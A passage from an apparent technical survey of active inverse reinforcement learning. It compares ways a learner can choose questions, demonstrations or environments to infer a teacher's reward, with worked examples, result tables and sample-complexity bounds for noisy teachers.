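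Melo and Lopes (2013), in *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, adapt the method to noisy teachers. Their learner lowers the probability of a contradicted candidate instead of discarding it. It scores each state by

W(s) = maxₐ Σ P(R) h(s, a, R),

where the sum runs over the candidate rewards, and h is +1 if action a is optimal under R and −1 if it isn't. If every candidate has exactly one optimal action in s, W is simply 2P − 1, where P is the probability that the learner's favourite action is the best one. The learner asks where W is lowest, which is where it has the least confidence in its favourite.

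The learner updates its beliefs using a fixed assumed error rate, which must be at least as high as the teacher's true rate. Suppose there are two actions and the teacher is wrong 5% of the time. If the learner assumes 20%, each answer shifts the odds between two candidate rewards that predict different answers by a factor of 4, whereas the true rate would justify a factor of 19. The learner learns more slowly, but a few mistakes are less likely to make it assign the true reward a very low probability. Melo and Lopes prove that, under suitable conditions, the probability of choosing the wrong candidate falls exponentially with the number of answers.

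The full method has another rule for cases where the learner seems confident in every state. It looks for two states between which only one candidate's optimal action differs. If the learner's favourite action also differs between them, that candidate must hold a large share of the probability. Asking about either state tests that candidate, so the learner picks one of the two at random.

If every policy is optimal under some candidate reward function, the learner cannot infer anything about other states from an answer in one state. The teacher then has to answer in every state, and choosing the order of the questions can do little to reduce their number. Active learning therefore depends on the learner already knowing something that connects the states, such as that all muddy states have the same reward.

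The method allows for noise when it interprets answers but not when it chooses questions. W is 0 both at the fork where the penalty for mud is 2 or 4 and at one where it is 2.75 or 3.25, but the routes at the second fork differ by only 0.25. A walker with β = 2 takes the better one only 62% of the time, so the answer provides 0.04 bits, compared with 0.47 at the first fork. *Noisy Bayesian Active Learning* (2013) reaches a similar conclusion by treating each candidate as a hypothesis in a statistical test. Its lower bound suggests that noisy binary search is not optimal in general.

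The type of noise also matters. *Adaptive Submodularity* (2010) points out that an earlier guarantee for noisy binary search covers independent errors but not *persistent* ones, which recur whenever the learner repeats the question. Golovin and colleagues' alternative to binary search, EC², has guarantees even if the errors are correlated. It links every two hypotheses that call for different decisions and picks the question expected to cut the most links. It therefore doesn't try to distinguish hypotheses that lead to the same decision.

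### Asking where a mistake would be expensive

None of these scores takes account of how much a wrong action would cost. Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019), in *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, rank states by the regret that the learner's present policy might have. They use the *value at risk*, a measure from finance. At the 95% level, it is the regret that the policy will stay within with probability 0.95. The procedure is:

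1. Draw rewards from the posterior, and find the policy that is optimal for the most probable one.
2. For each state s and each sampled reward, compute the regret V\*(s) − V^π(s) of that policy.
3. Sort the regrets for each state and take the value 95% of the way up the list.
4. Ask the teacher for the right action in the state where this value is highest, and update the posterior.
5. Stop when the highest value falls below a chosen limit.

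The last step is a practical advantage because its limit has a clear meaning, unlike an entropy limit such as 0.3 bits. The learner can express regret as a percentage of the best achievable value and stop when it is confident of being within, say, 5% of that value.

Brown and colleagues illustrate the method on a small grid where several states lie next to blue squares of unknown value. With policy entropy, the learner asks about two of these states in a row. With value-at-risk, it moves on after the first, because every route from that part of the grid crosses a blue square. The best route there is the same whatever blue is worth, so the regret is zero, as it is in a jail.

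This score can lead the learner to ask about the wrong state. In an example from Bajgar and colleagues, there are two states, and both actions in the first lead to the second. In the first state, one action earns 2 and the other loses 2. In the second, one earns 10 and the other loses 10. The learner doesn't know which action is which in either state. With γ = 0.9, a policy that is wrong in both states has a regret of 4 + 0.9 × 20 = 22 from the first state and 20 from the second. These regrets are also the values at risk, so the learner asks about the first state, although most of the possible loss comes from the decision in the second.

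If the task is equally likely to start in either state, the average regret before asking is 10.5. A reliable answer in the first state reduces it to 9.5, and one in the second reduces it to 1. Bajgar and colleagues print 6 + 10γ for the starting value, but their calculation gives 6 + 5γ. They also list the average regrets of the two states, 2 + 10γ and 10, as the values at risk, which are twice as large. Neither error affects the ranking. As a simple remedy, they suggest counting only the loss from the action taken in the state itself. The example did not reflect typical performance in their experiments, where value at risk was one of the stronger methods.

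A question with high value at risk often gets an informative answer from a Boltzmann-rational teacher, who rarely makes mistakes that lose a lot of reward. But value at risk does not measure informativeness directly, and the correlation disappears if the teacher makes mistakes at random. The score also excludes any loss with a probability below 5%, however severe, so a learner that must avoid rare disasters needs a higher level than 95%.

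### Information about the reward

Bajgar and colleagues use the expected information gain itself as a score. Their *Reward-EIG* is the mutual information between the reward and the trajectory τ that the teacher would produce from s₀:

score(s₀) = I(τ; R) = E[log₂ p(τ | R) − log₂ p(τ)].

There are two ways to compute this. The learner could work out a new posterior for every possible answer and see how much its entropy has fallen, but this is slow. In Brown and colleagues' tests, an earlier method that had to repeat its inference for the many ways a person might mark a trajectory took 866 seconds per question, compared with 0.01 seconds for value at risk. The formula above needs only the posterior that the learner already has. Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Information Theoretic Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, estimate it by simulation:

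1. Draw N rewards from the posterior.
2. For each reward, simulate trajectories that a Boltzmann-rational teacher with that reward would produce from s₀.
3. For each trajectory, compute its probability under the reward that generated it and its average probability under all N rewards.
4. Take the logarithm of the ratio between the two, and average over all the trajectories.

The dynamics cancel out of the ratio, leaving only the probabilities of the teacher's actions. At the fork where the penalty for mud is 2 or 4, the walker takes the better route with probability 0.88, while that route's average probability over the two rewards is 0.5. The estimate approaches 0.88 × log₂(0.88/0.5) + 0.12 × log₂(0.12/0.5) = 0.47 bits, as before. In the jail, the two probabilities are always equal, so every logarithm is 0.

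Simulating many trajectories from every state takes time, so Bajgar, Gould and colleagues first simulate a few from each. They then add more wherever the estimated score plus three times its uncertainty is highest, which focuses the sampling on states that could still be the best. Sampling all states equally required about twice as many trajectories to do as well. In the later experiments, drawing the posterior samples took between 5 seconds and 5 minutes per question, and computing any of the scores added almost no time.

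The estimate has an upper limit, which matters for long trajectories. The average in step 3 includes the reward that generated the trajectory, so the ratio cannot exceed N and the estimate cannot exceed log₂ N, which is about 6.6 bits with 100 samples. If several starting states would provide more information than this, the learner can't tell which is best.

Information gain can also rank other kinds of questions. Villin and colleagues use it to choose the dynamics, and *Asking Smarter Questions* uses it to choose comparisons. If the learner expects the person to ignore a feature in a comparison, it sets that feature's β to zero when predicting the answer.

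How well information gain works for choosing questions depends on the accuracy of the posterior and the error model. *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization* (2026) found that noise raised the number of questions a learner needed but increased the relative advantage of choosing them well. It also reports that in problems with many dimensions, the sampled rewards can disagree strongly in regions where the learner has hardly any data, and information gain can lead the learner to ask about these regions even if they matter little for the task. The paper therefore adds a term that favours pairs of options close to the boundary between "better" and "worse".

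*Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) argues that mutual information can be a questionable measure of a learner's ignorance. This is less of a problem for choosing questions, because mutual information is exactly the expected fall in entropy from hearing the answer. The harder issue is whether the learner should try to reduce its uncertainty about the whole reward.

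### Information about mistakes

For apprenticeship learning, Bajgar and colleagues replace the reward in the formula with the learner's regret. The most direct version, information about total regret, has a serious flaw. Suppose a safe action earns 0, and of two risky actions, one earns 50 and the other loses 100. The learner doesn't know which is which, so each risky action is worth −25 on average and the learner plays safe. Its regret is 50 whichever risky action is the good one. Because the regret is not uncertain, the score is 0, even though the learner is certainly making a mistake that one good answer could correct.

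The solution is to record the regret separately for each alternative action. If the learner's policy π takes the action π(s), its *immediate regret* relative to action a is

max{0, Q\*(s, a) − Q\*(s, π(s))}.

In the example, the immediate regret relative to the first risky action is either 50 or 0. The learner doesn't know which, so a question about this state has a positive score.

Bajgar and colleagues then sort each immediate regret into one of three categories:

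- "Correct" means that the immediate regret is 0.
- "Approximately correct" means that it is above 0 but below (1 − γ)ε.
- "Not correct" means that it is (1 − γ)ε or more.

Here ε is the total regret the user will accept. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the threshold is 0.01. A policy that loses less than 0.01 in every state loses less than 0.01 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = 0.1 in total. The score, *PAC-EIG*, is the mutual information between the teacher's trajectory and E, the set of categories for all states and actions. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", the kind of regret guarantee that Bajgar and colleagues want.

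The middle category is there for the proof. With only two categories, regrets just below and just above the threshold would be classed differently, although the teacher would behave almost identically in both cases, so an answer could hardly distinguish them. The third category leaves a clear gap between "correct" and "not correct", so the teacher's behaviour must differ noticeably between them. Bajgar and colleagues use this to prove that until the learner reaches its goal, some question always provides at least a minimum amount of information, so the learner can't get stuck as it does with action entropy.

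The proof also requires an unusual policy during learning. In each state, the learner provisionally picks the action most likely to be optimal, not the one with the highest average value. In the example above, it would pick one of the risky actions. The learner should use this policy only to choose questions, not to act.

To estimate PAC-EIG, the learner draws Q-values from its posterior and works out the categories for each sample. It groups samples with identical categories and averages the teacher's action probabilities within each group. The rest of the calculation is the same as for Reward-EIG, with groups in place of single rewards.

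This can fail to separate the two scores on a large problem. A grid with 100 states and 5 actions has 400 categories, so a few hundred samples will probably all be different at first. Each group then contains one sample, and the PAC-EIG estimate is identical to the Reward-EIG estimate. This may be why the two performed similarly on a grid of this size. In an earlier version of their paper, Bajgar and colleagues suggest using only the categories for states near the trajectory, which would make the groups larger.

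A variant multiplies each immediate regret by how often the policy is expected to visit the state, with later visits discounted. On the 100-state grid, which had only two starting states, this variant did much better than the plain score because it completely ignores states that the policy never visits. It ignores only those states. A wrong action in a rarely visited state moves from "not correct" to "approximately correct", but finding out whether it is "approximately correct" or "correct" still counts as information.

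For the same reason, PAC-EIG scores the two states in the value-at-risk example almost equally. One answer could prevent a loss of 20 and the other a loss of 4, but each resolves about 1 bit of uncertainty about the categories. Under Bajgar and colleagues' own three-way definition, raising ε would not make the score favour the more important state, although they say a large enough ε would.

The table shows each score at four forks, for a single choice at each fork by a walker with β = 2. It assumes that the learner only needs to find the best route at that fork. The learner should ask at forks with a high score, except in binary search, where it should ask at forks with a low W.

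| Cost of the mud | Action entropy | Policy entropy | Binary search, W | Value at risk | Reward-EIG | PAC-EIG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 3 | 1.00 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 or 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 1 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 2.75 or 3.25 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 1 or 2.5 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1 | 0 | 0.11 | 0 |

In the last row, an answer cannot improve the route, so PAC-EIG is 0, but it would still improve the estimate of the mud penalty, so Reward-EIG is positive. A learner that will later face the map with two consecutive muddy squares should use Reward-EIG here, or include that map when it calculates its regret.

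### Testing whether a system maximises anything

All these scores are based on the assumption that the teacher is trying to maximise some reward. Krishnamurthy's monograph also describes how to choose questions that test this assumption. Its main example is a drone that manoeuvres in front of an unfamiliar radar to find out whether the radar adapts its settings to pursue a goal. The mathematics comes from economics, where it is easier to follow.

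In each round k, a tester sets the prices pₖ of several goods, and an agent with a budget of 1 buys quantities xₖ. The agent is a *utility maximiser* if some fixed function U, which rises with the quantity of each good, explains all its purchases as the best it could afford. Suppose there are two goods:

| | Prices | Quantities bought | Cost of the other round's purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Round 1 | 0.2 and 0.1 | 4 and 2 | 0.8 |
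| Round 2 | 0.1 and 0.2 | 2 and 4 | 0.8 |

In round 1, the agent could have bought the round 2 quantities and had money left over, so it must prefer what it bought in round 1. By the same reasoning, its choice in round 2 shows the opposite preference. No utility function can explain both choices.

*Afriat's theorem* turns this reasoning into a complete test. Some utility function explains the data if and only if there are numbers uₖ and λₖ > 0 such that, for every pair of rounds k and s,

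uₛ − uₖ − λₖ pₖ·(xₛ − xₖ) ≤ 0.

If the tester measures the quantities with some error, a utility maximiser can fail this test by accident. Krishnamurthy therefore allows some slack. The tester finds the smallest T ≥ 0 for which the inequalities have a solution after subtracting λₖT from the left-hand side. It then simulates the measurement errors nₖ many times and records the largest distortion they cause,

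M = max pₖ·(nₖ − nₛ), over all pairs of different rounds.

If M exceeds T in more than, say, 5% of the simulations, the errors could plausibly explain the violation, and the tester accepts that the agent is a utility maximiser. Otherwise the tester rejects that hypothesis. A true maximiser's data always satisfy the inequalities with a slack of M, so the smallest possible slack is never larger than M. The probability of wrongly rejecting a true maximiser is therefore at most 5%.

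The test can also accept an agent that is not a utility maximiser. If measurement error adds 2 to both quantities in round 1 of the example, the recorded purchases are 6 and 4 in round 1 and 2 and 4 in round 2. These fit a utility maximiser perfectly, so T is 0 and the tester accepts. The monograph also states a converse, that a slack no larger than M proves the agent is a maximiser, but this example contradicts it. The 5% guarantee does not depend on the converse.

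The choice of prices affects how often the tester makes this second mistake. If the prices were the same in every round, any purchases that used up the budget would fit some utility function, and the test could never expose an agent that buys at random. The tester needs prices that give such an agent opportunities to contradict itself by more than the measurement error. Krishnamurthy searches for them by trial and error:

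1. Start with any set of positive prices for all the rounds.
2. Move every price up or down by a small fixed amount, choosing each direction at random, and estimate how often the test misses an agent that is not a maximiser. Do the same with all the directions reversed.
3. Use the difference between the two results to estimate which way to change the prices, and take a small step in that direction.
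4. Repeat with smaller and smaller steps.

Each step of the search needs only two estimates of the error rate, however many prices there are. The search leads to prices that no small change would improve, but these may not be the best overall. The search also needs responses from agents that are not maximisers, to measure how often the test misses them. The tester must therefore have some idea of how such agents behave, and prices that reveal a random buyer might not reveal one that follows a fixed habit.

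The method allows for errors in measurement but not for errors by the agent. A person with clear preferences who makes one careless purchase can fail Afriat's test. For such cases, the monograph describes measures of how close the data come to passing. One, the Houtman–Maks index, is the largest fraction of rounds that a single utility function can explain. In the two-round example it is one half, the lowest possible value for two rounds. A person who makes one mistake in 50 rounds would score at least 0.98.

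## Choosing the environment in which the teacher acts

Most of the questions discussed so far concern different states of a single environment. A learner can also change the dynamics, for example by moving a wall in a maze or altering the road conditions in a driving simulator, and watch the same teacher pursue the same reward under the new rules. This is practical when changing the environment is much easier than getting more of the teacher's time. It can also reveal parts of the reward that no question within the original environment could.

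### What one maze hides

Suppose a walker can go home along a street, or through a garden and then a courtyard. The learner knows that the street has a total reward of 0, but doesn't know the garden's reward, g, or the courtyard's, c. If a walker with β = 2 takes the garden route on 88% of trips, the learner can infer that g + c is about 1. Observing more trips will only make the estimate of this sum more precise. The walker never passes through the garden without the courtyard, or the courtyard without the garden, so rewards of 0.5 and 0.5 will fit the trips just as well as 2 and −1.

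Now suppose the door to the courtyard is closed and an open gate leads from the garden straight home. The walker will take the garden route 73% of the time if g is 0.5 and 98% if g is 2, so ten or twenty trips should be enough to tell the two values apart.

This is an example of the ambiguity, described at the start, over how much reward arrives immediately and how much comes later. If the courtyard's reward is raised and the garden's is lowered by the same amount, the two changes cancel out only while the garden leads to the courtyard.

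A single maze reveals even less about the rewards if the teacher is perfect. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) gives an example in which the teacher always takes a shortest path to a square x and stays there. This could mean that only x has a reward, or that a square y on the way has a smaller one. The teacher's behaviour in a second maze, with different walls, shows that y has a reward too. In a third maze, the teacher prefers y at a distance of 4 steps to x at a distance of 11. With a discount factor of 0.9, this would mean that y's reward is at least 0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48 times x's. If the teacher still chose x when it was only 5 steps further away than y, the ratio could be at most 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59. The learner can therefore estimate the ratio of the two rewards by moving walls.

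*Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives a condition under which observing a noisy teacher in two environments is enough to determine its reward up to a constant. Observing the teacher in one environment leaves one unknown number for every state. Two environments leave twice as many unknowns, but the reward is the same in both, which gives one equation for every pair of state and action. The condition is that these equations leave only one number free, and checking it requires only the dynamics. It held for all 100 pairs of randomly generated environments in one test, and for two versions of a 100-square grid that differed only in how often a move went astray.

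Some parts of a reward can't be learned from any number of environments. A teacher who likes sunshine but can't influence the weather will behave the same however much they like it. The paper proves that such factors outside the teacher's control always leave the reward ambiguous, but this may do no harm. In a grid with random wind, four environments with different winds were enough to find the optimal policy for a new wind pattern, although the reward remained ambiguous.

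These results assume that the learner knows the teacher's exact action probabilities. In that case, almost any two different environments may be enough. With a limited number of demonstrations, the learner also has to consider how informative a demonstration in each environment would be.

### Repeated tasks and designed mazes

*Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin, Jiang and Singh, 2017) shows how fast a learner could find the reward if it could set any task. In its setup, the teacher can either stay in the current state or move to a reference state with a reward of 0. The learner adds a known bonus or penalty to each state and sees whether the teacher stays. Each demonstration halves the range of possible rewards for every state at once. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, seven demonstrations determine all of them to within 0.01, however many states there are.

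Amin and Singh's earlier method gets a similar result by changing only the dynamics. It lets the teacher choose between staying in a state and taking a gamble that leads to either the best or the worst state, and adjusts the odds until the teacher is indifferent. Both methods assume a perfect teacher who reveals what they would do from every state. Like generalised binary search, both methods can fail after a single wrong answer.

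Amin and colleagues also consider a learner that cannot choose its tasks. It proposes a policy for each task and receives a demonstration only if the policy is seriously suboptimal. It makes at most on the order of d² log(d/ε) such mistakes, where d is the number of reward parameters and ε is the loss that the teacher tolerates. This learner may never identify the reward. For instance, if the same task keeps coming up, it can copy the first demonstration and learn nothing more.

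In practice, a learner can usually choose only from a limited set of environments. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2022) proposes a rule for this case. For each environment, the learner finds the policy with the lowest expected regret under its posterior over rewards. It then asks for a demonstration in the environment where that policy's expected regret is highest. If this regret is zero in every available environment, the posterior's average reward already gives an optimal policy in each of them.

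A maze with three goals and several strips of lava illustrates the rule. In a fixed maze, the teacher always walks to the nearest goal, so the learner never finds the other two. With three mazes chosen by the rule and two demonstrations in each, the learner found all three goals and most of the lava. With three random mazes, it did not find all the goals.

A larger test used a maze with continuous movement and three simulated robots. The learner saw 50 demonstrations and then acted in 10 new environments. A score of 100 matches the teacher, and 0 matches random behaviour.

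| Task | Environments chosen by the rule | Random environments | One environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous maze | 71 | 53 | 52 |
| Hopper | 52 | 56 | 34 |
| HalfCheetah | 35 | 40 | 16 |
| Swimmer | 69 | 53 | 44 |

The rule did better than using a single environment on every task. Its advantage over random choice is much less certain, because it led on only two tasks and the results varied too much between runs for either lead to be conclusive.

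### Measuring what an environment reveals

Villin and colleagues developed a rule with a guarantee. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the teacher is Boltzmann-rational with a known β and accounts for the randomness of its own later choices. A variant of the theory covers teachers who deviate from this model.

They measure information by the curvature of the teacher's optimal value. For a choice between two actions with Q-values Q₁ and Q₂, this teacher's optimal value, which includes a bonus for randomness, is

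V = (1/β) ln(exp(βQ₁) + exp(βQ₂)).

The slope of V with respect to Q₁ is p, the probability of action 1. The curvature is the rate at which this slope changes, βp(1 − p), so it measures how strongly the teacher's behaviour responds to a small change in the reward. Where the curvature is zero, behaviour doesn't respond, and no number of demonstrations will help. The curvature equals the Fisher information from the section on varying teachers, divided by β.

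With several unknown rewards, the curvature is a matrix H that gives a value for every combination of changes. Suppose the garden's reward g and the courtyard's reward c are both 0.5. On the original map, changing g by Δg and c by Δc gives a curvature of 0.21 × (Δg + Δc)², which is zero if the two changes cancel. On the map with the gate, the curvature is 0.39 × (Δg)². The sum is positive for every nonzero change, so the two maps together determine both rewards.

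The learner adds up the curvature matrices of all the environments it has used, once for each round of demonstrations. If the total after k rounds is Hₖ, the score for an environment P is

gain(P) = max over v of (vᵀ H_P v) / (vᵀ Hₖ v),

where v is a direction in which the reward could change. The score is high if P would reveal a lot about something the learner knows little about. The full procedure is:

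1. Visit the available environments in turn, an order known as *round-robin*, for a warm-up period.
2. Estimate the reward from all the demonstrations so far.
3. Use this estimate to simulate the teacher in every environment, and compute the curvatures and gains.
4. Ask for demonstrations in the environment with the highest gain, and return to step 2.

Suppose nine of the ten available maps are copies of the original and the tenth has the gate. After n₁ trips on the copies in total and n₂ trips on the map with the gate, the gain is 1/n₁ for each copy and 1/n₂ for the map with the gate. The learner therefore divides its trips evenly between the two kinds of map, making 50 of 100 trips on the map with the gate, whereas round-robin would make only 10.

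In their experiments, Villin and colleagues replace the maximum over directions with the logarithm of a determinant, a score that combines all the directions. The guarantee covers this version too. Choosing an environment takes little computation, because the learner already computed the policies it needs while estimating the reward. Environment design requires solving many more planning problems, and their number grows with every round.

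### What the guarantee covers

Villin and colleagues prove that, after the warm-up, the worst-case regret across the available environments is at most of the order of

d\* d_U / N,

ignoring logarithms, where N is the total number of trajectories. Here d_U is the number of independent reward directions that the environments can reveal between them. The *effective dimension* d\* also accounts for randomness in the teacher and the environment, and equals d_U/β if the environment itself is deterministic.

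The regret falls as 1/N, although the error in the reward falls only as 1/√N. When the estimated reward is close to the true one, the resulting policy is close to the best one, and the value is almost flat near its maximum. A small error e in the reward therefore causes a regret of about ½ eᵀH_P e, so halving the error reduces the regret to a quarter.

This formula does not depend on the number of environments, so adding 1,000 more copies of the original map would not slow the learner down after the warm-up. The corresponding bound for round-robin is proportional to the number of environments. The new bound is better only if there are more environments than reward directions, and the experiments had fewer. The random environments had 100 reward parameters and came in sets of 10, and the mazes had 245 parameters and came in sets of at most 100. So the theory does not explain active selection's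 advantage in those tests.

For an environment outside the set, the bound has an extra term for parts of the reward that none of the available environments reveals. More demonstrations cannot reduce this term, but a better set of environments can.

The guarantee also depends on the warm-up. The learner doesn't know the true reward, so it must use the curvature at its estimated reward, which is a reliable substitute only if the estimate is already close. The proof therefore requires a minimum amount of information in every direction before active selection starts. Villin and colleagues call this requirement conservative but do not calculate it for their experiments. With their settings of β = 20 and 100 steps per trajectory, the formulas imply a warm-up of at least about a billion trajectories. The experiments used 100 trajectories in total, so the guarantee does not directly apply to them.

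### Random environments

Villin and colleagues compared the full method with a version that skips the warm-up, round-robin, environment design, and learning from a single environment. They ran each test 20 times with simulated teachers. The learner saw one trajectory per round, and the warm-up used a third of the budget.

The first test used sets of 10 random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. When all 10 gave the same information about the reward, every method did about equally well, and copying the teacher was also competitive. Active selection helped most in "arbitrarily diverse" sets, in which some environments resembled one another and others were unusual. There the learner concentrated on the environments most like the rest and on the most unusual one, much as it would with nine copies and a gate.

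After 100 trajectories, Villin and colleagues tested each method in 1,000 new environments. The table gives the worst-case regret, multiplied by 100.

| Method | Trained on "uniformly diverse" sets | Trained on "arbitrarily diverse" sets |
|---|---|---|
| Active selection without warm-up | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active selection with warm-up | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Environment design | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Round-robin | 3.15 | 19.59 |
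| One environment, inferring the reward | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| One environment, copying the behaviour | 15.05 | 20.01 |

In the second column, active selection without a warm-up reduced the worst-case regret by about a third compared with round-robin. In the first column, the choice among the 10 environments made little difference as long as the learner used several. These sets of environments were also much less diverse than intended. The design aimed for an angle of 45° between the parts of the reward that different environments hide, but the reported average is below 2°. The small gap in the first column therefore doesn't show how much active selection would help if the environments were all very different.

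### Why the learner chose mazes without a solution

The second test used 100 mazes on a 7 × 7 grid, with three goals where the teacher could wait and collect a reward. Without a warm-up, active selection needed 20 trajectories to reach the worst-case regret that round-robin reached with 100. The version with a warm-up caught up after about 60 trajectories. Active selection also beat round-robin and environment design when there were only 5 or 20 mazes to choose from.

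About a third of the mazes had no solution, because walls cut the teacher off from every goal. The learner often chose these unsolvable mazes. In a solvable maze, the teacher heads for a goal and waits there, which reveals little about the other squares. In an open maze with no reachable goal, the teacher wanders at random and visits many squares without favouring any, which shows that none of them has a reward that the others lack.

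With β = 20, the evidence is strong. Waiting and walking into a wall both leave the teacher on the same square. If waiting there earned a reward of even 0.1, the teacher would choose it exp(20 × 0.1) ≈ 7.4 times as often as walking into the wall.

In an unsolvable but open maze, the absence of a preference is informative, because a reward on any reachable square would change the teacher's behaviour. Kleine Buening and colleagues' claim that unsolvable mazes provide no information does hold for the jail in the previous section.

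This result depends heavily on the model of the teacher. A person in a maze with no way to the goal might search for a gap in the wall, stand as close to the goal as possible or give up. A learner that expected random wandering would interpret any of these as a preference for particular squares. With human teachers, it would be sensible either to tell them when the goal is out of reach or to leave out unsolvable environments.

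### Why skipping the warm-up worked

The warm-up made the results worse in the mazes and in the arbitrarily diverse sets. Villin and colleagues also varied its length in the diverse sets. A warm-up of a third of the budget increased the worst-case regret by about 15%, and warm-ups of up to half the budget increased it by no more than 30%. Using round-robin throughout roughly tripled the regret.

The example with ten maps shows why a short warm-up does little harm. After 50 of its 100 trips, a round-robin learner has made 45 on the copies and 5 on the map with the gate. It can still reach 50 of each by spending 45 of the remaining trips on the map with the gate. After 80 round-robin trips, it has made 72 on the copies and 8 on the map with the gate, so it can make at most 28 on the map with the gate. In the maze test, the warm-up delayed active selection but was too short for the learner to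 visit each of the 100 mazes even once.

Villin and colleagues suggest that active selection may make a separate warm-up unnecessary. An environment that reveals something entirely new has a very high gain, so the learner tries it early. The learner can tell which reward directions an environment reveals without knowing the reward, because they depend only on the dynamics. The reward affects only how much information the environment gives about each direction. A poor early estimate of the reward may therefore lead to a less efficient choice, but it is unlikely to make the learner overlook a whole part of the reward.

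The learner still benefits from updating its estimate as it goes. Villin and colleagues tested a version that picks all the environments in advance, as if the teacher acted at random. This version was competitive in the arbitrarily diverse sets but did worse than round-robin in the mazes. How much a maze reveals depends on where the goals are, and a learner that picks every maze before the first demonstration cannot take this into account.

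## How many noisy answers are needed, with and without a choice of questions

An active learner never has to do worse than a passive one. *Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (2014) points out that it could ask about randomly drawn situations and run the passive method on the answers. How much better it can do depends mainly on the teacher's mistakes. Choosing the questions can reduce 500 answers to nine when the teacher is perfect, but may save only a fixed proportion of them when the teacher is noisy.

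### Finding a threshold

Suppose the penalty for mud, m, could be anything from 0 to 10, and the learner can set the total penalty x of the dry path. A perfect walker steps into the mud whenever m is below x, so each choice shows whether m is below x. The learner can set x to 5, then to 2.5 or 7.5 depending on the answer, and keep halving the range. After n answers, the midpoint of the remaining range is within 10/2ⁿ⁺¹ of m, so nine answers locate m to within 0.01.

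If x is random, most answers only confirm what the learner already knows. The average error after n answers is about 5/n, so the same accuracy takes about 500 answers. *Interactive Machine Learning* (Zhu, 2023) and *Exponential Savings in Agnostic Active Learning through Abstention* (Puchkin and Zhivotovskiy, 2021) use this kind of search as the standard example of what active learning can achieve. In general, an error of ε requires on the order of log(1/ε) answers to chosen questions, or 1/ε to random ones.

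### Repeating a question

A single wrong answer can ruin this search, as it can generalised binary search. The simplest remedy is to ask each question several times and go with the majority. If each answer is right with probability p and the errors are independent, Hoeffding's inequality says that the majority of n answers is wrong with probability at most

exp(−2n(p − ½)²).

For 95% confidence, the inequality requires n to be at least ln 20 / (2(p − ½)²). When the gap between two actions is 1, a walker with β = 2 is right 88% of the time, and the formula gives 11 repeats. A walker with β = 0.5 is right 62% of the time and needs about 101 by the same formula. The inequality overestimates the number needed, and an exact calculation gives 3 and about 45. By either method, the less reliable walker has to answer roughly ten times as often or more.

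For a Boltzmann-rational teacher, p − ½ is close to βΔ/4 when the gap Δ is small, so the number of repeats is about 24/(βΔ)². With β = 2 and Δ = 0.1, that is 600. In binary search, each step brings x closer to m and shrinks the gap, so the last few questions need far more repeats than all the earlier ones.

### Errors close to the boundary

If the teacher's mistakes are random slips, every step of the search needs about the same number of repeats. Kääriäinen (2006) shows that any active method designed for perfect answers can be adapted to such errors. *Robust Interactive Learning* (2011) finds that this increases the number of answers needed by constant and logarithmic factors.

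Repeating every question is not the most economical way to do it. Castro and Nowak (2008), in *Minimax Bounds for Active Learning*, describe a search that keeps a probability for every possible threshold and asks at the median. After each answer, the learner multiplies the probabilities on the side the answer favours by 2p and those on the other side by 2(1 − p). For p = 0.88, these factors are 1.76 and 0.24, so a wrong answer makes the true threshold less likely without ruling it out. For a version that asks only at points on a grid, the average error after n answers, as a fraction of the original range, is at most

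√2 exp(−n(p − ½)²/2).

The error still falls exponentially, but more slowly the noisier the teacher is.

Castro and Nowak's main result concerns teachers who become less reliable near the threshold. They suppose that p − ½ grows like the distance from the threshold raised to some power b. Here ε is the *excess error*, meaning how much more often the learner's rule mispredicts the teacher's answer than the best possible rule does. Ignoring logarithms, the number of answers needed is of the order of

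- (1/ε)^(2b/(b+1)) if the learner chooses its questions, and
- (1/ε)^((2b+1)/(b+1)) if the questions are random.

The formulas apply when b is above 0; b = 0 is the case of constant reliability, where choosing questions gives an exponential advantage. Boltzmann-rational teachers have b = 1, which Castro and Nowak consider the most relevant case in practice. Reducing the error tenfold then takes 10 times as many chosen answers or 32 times as many random ones. As b increases, answers stay close to a coin toss over a wider region, and both numbers approach 1/ε², so choosing questions hardly improves the rate.

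If there are two features and the boundary can be any curve of limited steepness, the exponential advantage disappears even with perfect answers, because the learner has to locate the boundary in many separate places. Reducing the error tenfold then takes 10 times as many answers if the learner chooses the questions, and 100 times as many if the questions are random. A reward with only a few unknown weights avoids this problem, because an answer about one part of the boundary also helps to locate the rest. *Rates of convergence in active learning* (2011) proves that active learning makes the error fall faster for many other classes of rule under similar noise conditions.

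### When the learner knows the error formula

Castro and Nowak's learner knows only roughly how errors depend on distance. A learner that knows the Boltzmann formula and the value of β can do better with random questions, because even the walker's mistakes at distant forks help locate m.

An answer at x provides Fisher information β²p(1 − p) about m. This is highest at x = m, where it equals β²/4, or 1 for β = 2. Its average over random values of x between 0 and 10 is about β/10, or 0.2 for β = 2, unless m is close to either end. The learner therefore needs about five times as many random answers as chosen ones at any target accuracy. The table gives the approximate number of answers needed to estimate m.

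| Teacher | Chosen, error 0.1 | Chosen, error 0.01 | Random, error 0.1 | Random, error 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 6 | 9 | 50 | 500 |
| Wrong 5% of the time at every fork | at most 49 | at most 72 | more than 50 | more than 500 |
| Boltzmann, with β = 2 known | 100 | 10,000 | 500 | 50,000 |

In the last row, choosing questions changes only the constant, but the constant can be large because it is proportional to β and to the range of possible penalties. With β = 20, it would be 50.

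For a learner that only needs to act well, the last row is also less bad than it looks, because the average regret falls as 1/n, as it does in Villin and colleagues' guarantee for choosing environments.

### Noise that the learner cannot avoid

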